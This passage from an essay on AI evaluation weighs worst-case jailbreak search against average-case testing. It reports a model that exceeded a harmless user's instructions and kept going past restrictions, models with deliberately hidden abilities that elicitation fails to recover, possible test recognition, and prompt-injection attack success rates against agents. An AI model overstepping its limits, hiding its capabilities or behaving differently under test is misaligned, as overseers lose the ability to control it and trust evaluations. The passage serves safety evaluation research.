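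Vetting users and refusing harmful requests, the safeguards that allowed OpenAI to release GPT-6 Astra, would have done little about this problem, because the user had asked for something harmless and the model exceeded its instructions. Capability and propensity were also hard to separate here. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. Persistence helps a model finish a long job, but it can also lead the model to keep going after it meets a restriction.

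### Whether worst-case search should decide

The case for basing decisions about catastrophic risk on worst-case search is that a single successful misuse could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 500 people each have an independent 1% chance of finding a way to misuse a model, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed, but these people would barely affect an average over ordinary users. A true upper limit on capability would also cover unprompted harm. If no input can get a model to carry out an attack, the model can't carry it out on its own initiative either, whatever its motives and whether or not it recognizes tests.

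Evaluators rarely have a true upper limit on what a model can do. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound, and neither fine-tuning nor a soft prompt recovered most of the hidden ability in the model that Le and colleagues built. Finding a dangerous capability is therefore a much stronger reason to add safeguards than failing to find one is to remove them. Redwood Research suggests allowing a safety margin for imprecise elicitation. An evaluator could estimate that margin by measuring how much ability the same search misses in locked models, though a natural weakness may behave differently from a planted one.

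Critics can answer that worst-case search misdirects effort because almost every model fails it. OpenAI considers it likely that any model built with deep learning has some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. If so, finding one is little help in judging whether this model is more dangerous than the last. The uplift trials suggest that many novices would fail even with a model that answered every question. Searching for strange prompts also leaves less time for incidents like the Hugging Face one, in which no malicious user was involved.

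Measuring how much effort a successful search takes answers part of this objection, because the effort can differ greatly between models even if all of them eventually fail. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried to redirect agents with malicious instructions hidden in material such as web pages. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can also use the successful prompts to improve their safeguards, as OpenAI did with the jailbreaks it found.

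The uplift trial results may not apply to skilled attackers or newer models. The concern about unprompted harm is harder to dismiss, because evaluators searching for jailbreaks could have found GPT-6.1 Astra highly resistant to misuse and still missed the reason OpenAI shelved it.
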